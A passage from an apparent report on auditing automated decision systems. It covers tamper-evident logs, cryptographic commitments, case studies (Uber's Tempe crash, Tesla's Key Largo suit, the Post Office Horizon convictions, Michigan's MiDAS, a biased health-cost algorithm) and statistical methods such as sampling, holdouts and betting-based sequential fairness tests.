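The log has no receipt for a decision that bypasses the software, such as when an official stops a payment by hand. An auditor can look for such cases by comparing the log with a count from another source. If the bank that makes the payments has 7,350 suspensions on file and the log contains 7,200, then 150 need an explanation. Accountants have long used this kind of check, and it works here because it only compares numbers of events.

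### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

A claimant might suspect that the agency uses a harsher rule for some people than for others. The simplest check is for an auditor to recalculate the 120,000 decisions from the rule and all the inputs. But the public would then have to trust the auditor. The agency can't publish the rule and the inputs instead, because that would help fraudsters and expose claimants' private data.

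Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), proposed a solution that uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment is like a sealed envelope on a table in public view. Nobody can read the contents, and the person who sealed it cannot change them. At the agency, it could work as follows:

1. Before the year begins, the agency hashes its rule together with a long random number and publishes the result. This is its commitment to the rule.
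2. For each claim, it makes similar commitments to the input and the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that the committed rule, applied to the committed input, gives the committed decision, without revealing the rule or the input.
4. The agency gives each claimant the random numbers for that person's own claim. The claimant can then check the data and the decision, and confirm that the proof refers to the same rule as everyone else's.

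This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. The agency could not secretly apply a second rule to decisions that carry a proof, or invent a new rule after seeing who had applied. The rule could still be unfair. The agency's software could flag group Y 1.6 times as often as group X and pass this test every time, because it would apply one rule consistently.

Zero-knowledge proofs take much more computing than the decisions they cover. A buyer also cannot assume that a product advertising them proves anything useful. Beshane's earlier paper described such a system, but its proof component was a dummy and the released software did not reproduce the reported performance. Beshane removed the component from the new version, which uses only hashes and signatures. A signature proves that a key holder signed a statement, but the statement can still be wrong about which model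 ran.

### An accurate log of a wrong decision

An auditor can use a chain, a published root and witnesses to establish the order of the entries, and to confirm that they existed by the publication date and that nobody has altered them since. The time written in an entry is less certain, because it comes from the agency's own clock.

The entry can still be false. Suppose the claimant's real income was 1,450 and a clerk typed 4,150. The log would preserve the wrong figure, and an auditor who looked only at the log would conclude that the software had processed the claim correctly. To find the mistake, someone would have to look at the claimant's payslip. Technical details can also be false. Beshane's prototype does not check the model name, user identity or time that other programs send it, so it would protect false details as well as true ones.

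Nor can the log establish that the suspension was right. That takes evidence of what happened afterwards, such as the result of the appeal.

Ojewale and colleagues accept that a log can show the order of events but not that one caused another. But a good log lets an auditor test for causes. If the agency still has model 4.2, the auditor can run claim 20,000 again with the correct income. If the score falls from 0.74 to 0.40, the typing error led to the flag. The auditor still would not know how the model combined the income with the other data, but the tribunal might not need to.

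### The Uber crash in Tempe

An investigation of a fatal crash shows how much a detailed log can reveal. One night in March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in its 2019 report:

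| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | Recognised the danger and began a one-second delay before braking, a feature meant to reduce false alarms |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

The log shows that the sensors worked and that Herzberg was visible to the system for more than five seconds. To explain why the system did not brake, the NTSB also needed to know how the engineers had designed it. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It was also not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Because Uber had kept the raw sensor data, it could later replay the scene with revised software, which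 began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

The driving data could not show what the safety driver was doing. Video from inside the car and records from a streaming service showed that she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

The news site The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He warned that the test cars were having frequent accidents and that some drivers lacked proper training. Even a complete recording from the car could not have shown that executives had received this warning.

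### Benavides v. Tesla

Investigators in the Uber case could get the data, but the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Tesla had to fight for it. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

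The car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes. For years, Tesla maintained that it did not have the file. An expert working for the victims' side then recovered data from the car's computer showing that it had uploaded the file, and Tesla found the file on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had made mistakes but had not deliberately hidden the evidence.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury's verdict concerned responsibility for the crash, not the handling of the data. Tesla said it would appeal.

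A signed receipt in the car would have helped the families by showing immediately that the file existed. A hash chain on Tesla's servers would only have protected a file they could not get. The same problem could arise at the benefits agency if the provider runs the software on its own servers. The AI Act requires a deployer to keep logs only when they are under its control. The agency's contract should therefore require the provider to hand over copies of the logs regularly, so that the agency has them before a claim is disputed.

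### The Post Office Horizon convictions

Between 1999 and 2015, courts in Britain convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices of offences such as theft and false accounting. Prosecutors had plenty of computer evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, but many of its records were wrong. They showed money missing from branches when none was missing.

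The law made these records hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its output. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The defendants rarely had such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the information about Horizon's faults.

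In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the branch manager's knowledge. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate the system and disclose its problems. Parliament overturned hundreds more in May 2024.

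A tamper-evident log could have exposed changes to old entries, but if a bug created a false shortfall, the log would have recorded it like any other figure. Transactions that Fujitsu staff added remotely would also have had valid hashes, and only an accurate record of who added them would have revealed their source. A prosecutor could even have made the false accounts look more convincing by proving that nobody had altered them.

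The public inquiry into the scandal published the first volume of its report in July 2025, covering the effects on the victims and their compensation. The Ministry of Justice had asked for evidence that January on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. One possible reform would make the side that relies on computer records disclose the system's known faults. The Horizon litigation supports this reform, because some of the most useful evidence for the branch managers came from Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted handing over.

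## What can the record of what happened to people show?

A log can accurately record a wrong decision, so an auditor also needs impact traces, the records of what happened to people afterwards. An eviction notice can be one, provided someone can link it to the right entry in a benefits agency's log.

Every kind of trace leaves some people out:

| Trace | How an auditor links it to a decision | Who is missing |
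|---|---|---|
| Appeals | The claim number in the tribunal's file | People who never got the letter, missed the deadline, or repaid money they did not owe |
| Reversals by the agency | The claim number and a reason code | People whose files nobody reopened |
| Complaints | Often only a name and a rough date | People who do not know that software flagged them, or who fear trouble if they complain |
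| Later outcomes, such as an eviction or a hospital stay | By matching the agency's records with those of a court or hospital | People who moved away, or whose losses no institution records |
| Incident reports | The system's name and version | People whose losses look too ordinary to count as an incident |

The reason code matters because a reversal does not always mean the flag was a mistake. The agency might restore a payment because the claimant later sent in a missing payslip.

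An incident report describes a harmful event and the system involved, and some laws set deadlines for filing one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a form with fields for the model's name and version, its intended and actual use, who was affected, and what may have contributed. The agency would need to add the claim number. Public incident databases are less useful for auditing one system, because an entry may describe a news event. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) cites an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software, which concerns the police's conduct rather than a particular failure of the software. The paper proposes collecting individual reports about one system and combining them. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whoever sets up a reporting scheme must specify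 which events and details to report, who must or may report them, and who receives the reports.

### What complaints can show about a group

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of the population. Suppose the agency receives 600 complaints about wrongful suspensions, and 350 of them, or 58%, come from group Y, which accounts for a third of the agency's claims. Group Y's share of the complaints is then 1.75 times its share of the claims.

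Group Y's complaint rate is 1.75 times the average, but its members might complain more readily, so the auditor has to assume a limit on how much more readily. If group Y makes at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrongful suspension as claimants do on average, its true rate of wrongful suspensions is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The auditor can't tell from the complaints whether 1.25 is a reasonable limit. If group Y complains less readily than average, perhaps because fewer of its members speak the official language, the true rate is more than 1.75 times the average.

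Dai and colleagues looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the statistical test, their method would have singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between late February and late March 2021. But they already knew which side effect to look for. They also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, using real data on who had been refused. At their lowest threshold, the method needed between 60 and about 2,000 complaints to find a group that lenders had treated unusually badly.

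### The algorithm that used cost to measure need

Researchers used later outcomes to find a serious bias in a commercial algorithm that US health systems relied on to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

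The researchers linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure readings and insurance bills, and compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. If the score had measured need equally well in both groups, patients with the same score should have been about equally ill.

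The problem was the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The hospital wanted to find patients who needed care, but the algorithm predicted how much they would cost. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some to get care, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors may also have contributed. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

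The researchers estimated the effect on selection with a simulation that replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital could not have reached 46.5% this way, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm had to predict. So the researchers also trained new models on information available in advance. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

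Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled people at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

After finishing their study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version, so the 84% is a test result and does not describe what happened to patients.

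### Why a log could not have revealed the bias

A complete log of this algorithm would have contained the previous year's bills and diagnoses, the score, and the hospital's decision, but not race, which the designers had left out of the inputs, or the patient's health the following year. Even an auditor who added race and checked the scores against the next year's bills would have found them accurate. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with how sick the patients were.

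*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) similarly concludes that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to record who chose a system's objective and what alternatives they considered. However, they mistakenly attribute the rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The retrained model reached only 26.7%.

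Giving a model more information about each patient can make this problem worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used an artificial dataset released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train two models that predict cost. One used 150 pieces of information about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but including it can make the model worse at identifying need.

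An auditor may not need a large dataset to notice a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a detection method on 1,024 patients from the same health-cost case, 3% of the available data, and reported that the method could identify the least biased of three labels. The auditor still needs a better label to compare with the bad one and must know the patients' race. Audits of hiring software often lack such demographic data.

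### How many of the flags were wrong?

Suppose 720 of the benefits agency's 7,200 flagged claimants appeal, and 432 of them win. That 60% success rate doesn't show what share of all the flags were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The 6,480 who didn't appeal could be mostly fraudsters, or they could include thousands of honest people.

For simplicity, this calculation counts every successful appeal as a wrong flag and every failed one as a correct flag. If the agency was right about everyone who did not appeal, 432 of the 7,200 flags were wrong, or 6%. If it was wrong about all 6,480 of them, the total rises to 6,912, or 96%. The appeals alone can't narrow this range.

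The agency can narrow it by reopening a random 200 of the 6,480 files. Suppose its reviewers find 30 errors, or 15%. Then:

wrong flags among people who did not appeal ≈ 0.15 × 6,480 = 972

all wrong flags ≈ 972 + 432 = 1,404

share of flags that were wrong ≈ 1,404 / 7,200 = 19.5%

Another random sample of 200 files would give a slightly different error rate. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 5 percentage points, so the error rate among people who did not appeal is probably between 10% and 20%. Adding the successful appeals gives an error rate of roughly 15% to 24% for all the flags.

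This works only if the sample is random and the reviewers can settle every case. If 20 of the 200 files were missing, the true number of errors in the sample could be anywhere from 30 to 50. The overall estimate would then lie between 19.5% and 28.5%, before allowing for chance. Two hundred files are also too few to compare groups X and Y well, because with 100 files from each, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for each group.

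Figures on American health insurers have the same gap. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private insurers in the public programme for older and disabled people. These insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Only 11.5% of the refusals were appealed, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. If the overturned refusals were wrong and the upheld ones were right, between 9% and 98% of all refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were. KFF adds that a successful appeal may only mean that the first request lacked the right documents.

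A high success rate on appeal is still a good reason to investigate. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) did so for nursing-facility admissions in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). According to a summary by the long-term-care association PALTmed (2026), patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals in June 2024, and insurers overturned 95% of those. The hospital association AHA reports that the inspector general also found a difference by who made the decision. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of the requests, refused 14% of them, while insurers that decided for themselves refused 11%. NaviHealth may have received harder cases, but insurers overturned 97% of its refusals that were appealed.

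Ranking organisations by how often their refusals are overturned on appeal is risky. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appealed refusals were overturned in Medicare Advantage and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. The marketplace insurers may have made fewer mistakes or been less willing to admit them.

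### Michigan's re-review of its fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reopened all its files instead of a sample. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system checked unemployment claims for fraud and often issued findings without human involvement. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, were resolved through appeals, partly because many people could not appeal in time. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify the accused properly in 2014. People who appealed usually won, and only 8% of appeals confirmed fraud.

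The state first re-examined some of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The results for all the cases that nobody had appealed came out in August 2017, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
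|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer had raised the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | About 70% |

The investigators may have made fewer mistakes than the computer, or they may have received clearer cases, but a 44% reversal rate is a poor record for human review either way.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An auditor who checked only for overpayments would therefore have found a much lower error rate. Intent mattered to the claimants because a finding of fraud brought a penalty. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The agency was judging its own past decisions, under new managers and political pressure, so an outside check on a sample of the reversals would have made the result more convincing.

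Michigan stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015, two years before it published the full results. It could have found the problem much sooner by checking 20 random files from the first month. With an error rate near 85%, most of those findings would almost certainly have been wrong.

### When the outcome never happens

A benefits agency can reopen a suspended claim because the claimant's payslips still exist. But if a bank refuses a loan, nobody will ever know whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

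In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls helping a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which was right, but there was no such record for loans that officers had refused and the software would have approved.

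Suppose the software would approve 600 applicants, of whom officers had approved 500 and refused 100. Of the 500 approved, 25 defaulted. If all 100 refused applicants would have repaid, the software's default rate is 25/600, or about 4%. If none would have repaid, it is 125/600, or about 21%. A larger dataset of the same kind would not narrow this range.

In many fields, some outcomes can be observed only after a particular decision. A court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes child-welfare offices that see some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, only for the families they investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring and financial auditing. Lending research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*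 (2025) found that testing an algorithm only on approved applicants gives a false picture of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

An auditor could try to estimate how rejected applicants would have fared from the outcomes of similar people who were approved. But a loan officer may have noticed something that is not in the data, such as an implausible business plan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results for such cases. To get a single figure, it has to assume that, among people with the same recorded data, the decision was unrelated to the outcome.

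Nobody at the benefits agency investigates the 112,800 claims that the software did not flag, so nobody knows how much fraud they contain. The agency could estimate this by investigating a random sample of them, mixed in with flagged claims so that the reviewers do not know which are which. This would also give the provider less distorted data for training the next version of the software. Similarly, a bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, although it will lose money on some of them.

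### Did the system cause the harm?

Suppose 9% of the claimants whose payments the agency suspends fall behind on their rent. Some of them would have fallen behind anyway. To find out how many, the auditor needs to know what happens to similar people whose payments continue.

The most reliable method is a random holdout. The agency could choose one in eight flagged claimants by lottery and keep paying them while it investigates. Of the 7,200 flagged claimants, 900 would keep their payments and 6,300 would have them suspended. If 5% of the 900 and 9% of the 6,300 fall behind on rent, the suspensions raise the rate by about 4 percentage points, or about 250 cases among the 6,300. Allowing for chance, the rise is probably between 2.4 and 5.6 points. This comparison measures the effect of suspending payments. To compare the software with the old paper procedure, the agency would have to assign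 some claims to that procedure at random.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring system predicted whether arrested people would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released, and recommended whether to require cash bail. The researchers gave the judge the recommendation in randomly selected hearings. The judge made the final decision in every case.

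The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. But seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the decisions. Following the system automatically would have produced worse decisions, mostly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The result fits the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews that evidence and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

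The random selection also avoids part of the selective labels problem. If a judge holds 1,000 hearings with the recommendation and 1,000 without, each group contains about the same number of people who would commit a crime if released without bail, even though nobody knows that number. Suppose the judge requires bail from 300 people without the recommendation and 280 with it, and the number of people who commit a new crime after release without bail rises from 70 to 75. With the recommendation, the judge has then required bail from about five fewer people who would have committed a crime and about 15 fewer who would not have. Nobody can identify those 15 people or say how many needless bail decisions remain.

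The ethical objection to holdouts is that an organisation should not decide by lottery who gets its help or bears its penalties, especially when people have not agreed to take part. If a hospital believes that its alerts save lives, switching them off for some patients looks indefensible. The usual reply is that nobody knows before a trial which group will be better off. An organisation that gives everyone an untested system is also experimenting on people, but it learns less. The Wisconsin design weakens the objection further, because a judge decided every case and the lottery affected only the advice the judge received.

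The reply is valid only while there is real doubt. Once Michigan knew that most of its automated findings were wrong, it could not have justified issuing more of them for the sake of a control group. An agency that uses a holdout should therefore decide in advance what result would make it stop.

Without a lottery, an auditor can compare people just above and just below a threshold. The benefits agency's software flags claims that score 0.70 or more. Claimants who score 0.69 and 0.71 are probably similar, but only the second group loses its payments. If rent arrears jump at 0.70, the suspension probably caused the jump, unless something else also changes at that score. The auditor learns little from this comparison about claimants who score 0.95.

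Comparing people just above and just below a score threshold can mislead when software scores the same person repeatedly. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) analyses hospital alerts that go out whenever a patient's risk score crosses a threshold. Some evaluators use each patient's highest score during the stay. But if an early alert leads to better care, it can keep a very sick patient's later scores down, so their highest score may be only just above the threshold. The evaluator then compares sicker patients above the threshold with healthier ones below it.

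In one of Hait's mathematical examples, alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others'. As a result, treatment that cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to increase it by 1 point. Using each patient's first score helps, provided that early and late treatment work equally well, but looking only at patients closer to the threshold does not. The benefits agency would face the same problem if it rescored claims every month, because a suspension could change a claimant's finances and therefore the next score.

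An auditor can also compare outcomes before and after the agency introduced the software. If rent arrears among claimants rose from 6% to 8%, the software might be responsible, but so might a rise in rents. The comparison is more informative if the agency introduced the software in some districts earlier than in others. If arrears rose from 6% to 7% over the same period in the districts without it, the software probably accounts for 1 point of the 2-point rise. This assumes that arrears would otherwise have risen equally in both sets of districts, which is doubtful if the agency started with the poorest ones. The agency also has to start collecting these figures before it introduces the software.

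## How can a running system be tested without false alarms?

If the benefits agency's software flags 8% of group Y's claims in the long run, the monthly figure will still vary between about 7% and 9% by chance. An auditor who checks every month has to distinguish this chance variation from real changes.

An auditor's test can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm is a reported disparity that does not exist. Unlike a false flag, it concerns the system as a whole. A missed harm is a real disparity that the test fails to detect. A test's power is its chance of detecting a disparity of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses one in five disparities of that size. With a fixed number of claims, the auditor can make one error rarer only by making the other more common, but having more claims lets the auditor reduce both.

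### How many claims are enough?

To compare two flag rates, p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs roughly this many claims from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For the agency's rates of 5% and 8%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,060

Group Y makes about 3,300 claims a month and group X twice as many, so the agency has enough data after about ten days. For a minority that makes 100 claims a month, collecting enough data would take more than ten months. The auditor could shorten this by using all of group X's claims instead of an equal number, which would give an almost exact estimate of group X's rate. The test would then need about 640 claims from the minority, which would still take more than six months to collect.

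If the auditor tests after one month anyway, with 100 claims from each group, the power is about 14%. The test will probably find nothing, even though the software flags the minority 1.6 times as often. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a study of audits of simulated medical software, list three possible reasons for a clean result: there is no disparity, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. The printed result looks the same in all three cases. Low power may also explain why studies of bias in educational software disagree, according to *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025). Those studies rarely have test samples of more than 2,000 students, and the paper suggests pooling data from several institutions.

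The gap appears squared in the formula, so small gaps are expensive to find. Telling 5% from 6.5% takes about 3,800 claims per group.

Error rates take even longer to compare, because they use only some of the claims. If 15% of group X's flags and 25% of the minority's were wrong, the auditor would have to reopen about 250 flagged files from each group to detect the difference. The minority has only eight flags a month, so collecting that many files would take more than two and a half years.

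Some groups are too small for any test. If a system refuses half of all applicants and all four members of a small group, the result could still be chance, because four refusals in a row would happen 6% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for groups of different sizes, so an auditor can know in advance when a test is pointless.

### Why repeated checking misleads

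The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Suppose the software treats both groups identically, and the auditor tests each month's new claims separately. The chance of no false alarms in twelve tests is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one during the year is 46%.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests, so that each has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. Each group then needs about 1,850 claims a month instead of 1,060, which groups X and Y easily have. But the auditor has to know the number of tests in advance, and a continuous audit has no planned end.

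Many auditors would instead add each month's claims to the earlier ones and test them all together. Successive tests then share data, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly, to roughly 20% after twelve evenly spaced tests. But *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that it approaches 100% as monitoring continues. The measured difference fluctuates by chance, so an auditor who is ready to stop at any moment will eventually see it cross the alarm threshold even when there is no real difference.

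*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys in which nothing had any effect and tested each one after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while tests designed for repeated checking kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

Banning early looks would not solve the problem because, as the statistics text *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) observes, nobody can enforce such a ban. A ban would also be wrong at the agency, because an auditor who has overwhelming evidence in February should not have to wait until December while claimants go without payments.

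### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that allows any number of looks. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system treats two groups differently. If the sceptic gets rich, the system probably does. At the agency, it would work as follows:

1. Start with a stake of 1, and choose a number λ (lambda), which sets how much of the stake to risk on the next pair of claims.
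2. Take the next claim from each group. Let Y be 1 if the software flags group Y's claim and 0 if it does not, and let X be the same for group X's claim.
3. Multiply the stake by 1 + λ(Y − X).
4. If the stake has reached 20, raise the alarm. Otherwise, go on to the next pair.

If λ is 0.25, the stake grows by a quarter when the software flags only group Y's claim and shrinks by a quarter when it flags only group X's. The stake stays the same when the software treats both claims alike, as it does in most pairs.

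If the two flag rates are equal, a gain is as likely as a loss of the same size, so the expected stake remains 1 however long the game lasts. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then shows that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If a large number of auditors played this fair game, each stopping at 20, and more than 5% got there, their stakes alone would bring the group's average above 1, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. The others could not bring the average back down, because a stake cannot fall below zero. But the average in a fair game cannot rise above its starting point, so no more than 5% can reach 20, regardless of when or how often anyone checks the results.

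At the agency the rates are not equal. The software flags only group Y's claim in 7.6% of pairs (0.08 × 0.95) and only group X's in 4.6% (0.05 × 0.92). Because the stake multiplies, its growth is easiest to follow in logarithms:

average growth per pair = 0.076 × ln 1.25 + 0.046 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.0037

pairs needed ≈ ln 20 / 0.0037 ≈ 800

Group Y makes that many claims in about a week. The 800 is an average, and roughly one run in ten would need more than 1,600 pairs.

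A λ of 0.25 is close to ideal for this disparity, but a real auditor does not know the disparity beforehand. With λ at 0.1, the test would take about 1,250 pairs. With λ at 0.5, the stake would tend to shrink despite the real disparity, because each loss would halve it and each win would increase it by only half. The false-alarm limit would still hold, but the auditor would probably miss the harm. Chugg and colleagues therefore start λ at zero and adjust it after each pair, using only the pairs already seen and keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative λ is a bet that the software treats group X worse.

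Groups rarely file claims at the same rate. The auditor can wait for a claim from the slower group and compare it with the average of the other group's claims since the last bet. This finds disparities affecting small groups sooner, because the average is much steadier than a single claim. If the software flagged 8% of the claims from the minority that makes 100 a month, a test with λ at 0.5 would find the disparity after about 400 of the minority's claims on average, or four months. Pairing each of those claims with a single claim from the other group would take about eight months.

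Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches, using public data about credit, income and health insurance. Without a correction, the ordinary tests sometimes found a real disparity sooner than betting did, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. They were usually slower once corrected.

### What can break the guarantee

The auditor must choose λ before seeing the pair. An auditor who looked first could bet heavily on the winning pairs and reach 20 even if the software were fair. Choosing the order of the claims after seeing the flags would have the same effect.

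The claims also have to be representative of their groups. If the fraud team sends the auditor mostly group Y claims from one troubled district, the stake may grow because of the district rather than the group. The auditor can correct for uneven selection by weighting the claims with Chugg and colleagues' method, but this slows the test and requires knowing or estimating how likely each kind of claim was to be selected.

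Repeat claimants are a less obvious source of false alarms. If the software flags the same people every month, a few unlucky members of group Y will produce a run of wins, each of which looks like new evidence. An auditor can avoid this by counting each person once.

A long fair period can make later unfairness slower to detect. Suppose the software flags 5% of both groups for three months while the auditor keeps λ at 0.25. Gains and losses are equally common, but a gain of a quarter followed by a loss of a quarter leaves less than the original stake. After 10,000 pairs, the stake will typically be less than a trillionth. If a new model then starts flagging 8% of group Y, the test will need about 9,000 more pairs to detect the change, which will take nearly three months instead of a week. Letting λ shrink towards zero while the groups look alike reduces the loss. The auditor can also start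 a new stake of 1 each month, keep the old ones running, and raise the alarm when the total reaches 20. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur, though the average wait for one is at least 20 months.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses restarts of this kind to monitor models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people repay early, and the models' predicted totals are wrong even if they still rank borrowers as well as before. One monitor therefore tracks the total. Another takes each month's total as given and checks only whether the people who repaid early were the ones with high scores.

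Xu ran the monitors on loans from Freddie Mac, a large US mortgage company, with data from January 2016 to August 2025 set aside for the final test. The monitor of totals raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged. The main test of the scores raised no alarm for either model, which suggested adjusting the totals rather than rebuilding the models. But a separate rule, which looks for any change in how well the scores work, signalled a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018.

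The agency could use the same distinction as Xu's method, although that method is not a fairness test. If a recession raised the flag rate from 6% to 8% in both groups, the auditor would need to ask whether fraud had risen. If the total stayed the same but group Y received more of the flags, the auditor would need to ask what had changed in the software or the claims.

### What size of gap matters?

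The simple betting test checks whether the two rates are exactly equal. With enough claims, it would raise the alarm over a gap of even a tenth of a percentage point. To ignore small gaps, the auditor can subtract a tolerance, ε, from each result and multiply the stake by 1 + λ(Y − X − ε). The table shows how long the test would then take to detect the agency's 3-point gap, using the best λ for each tolerance.

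| Tolerated gap | Pairs needed on average | Time at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | About a week |
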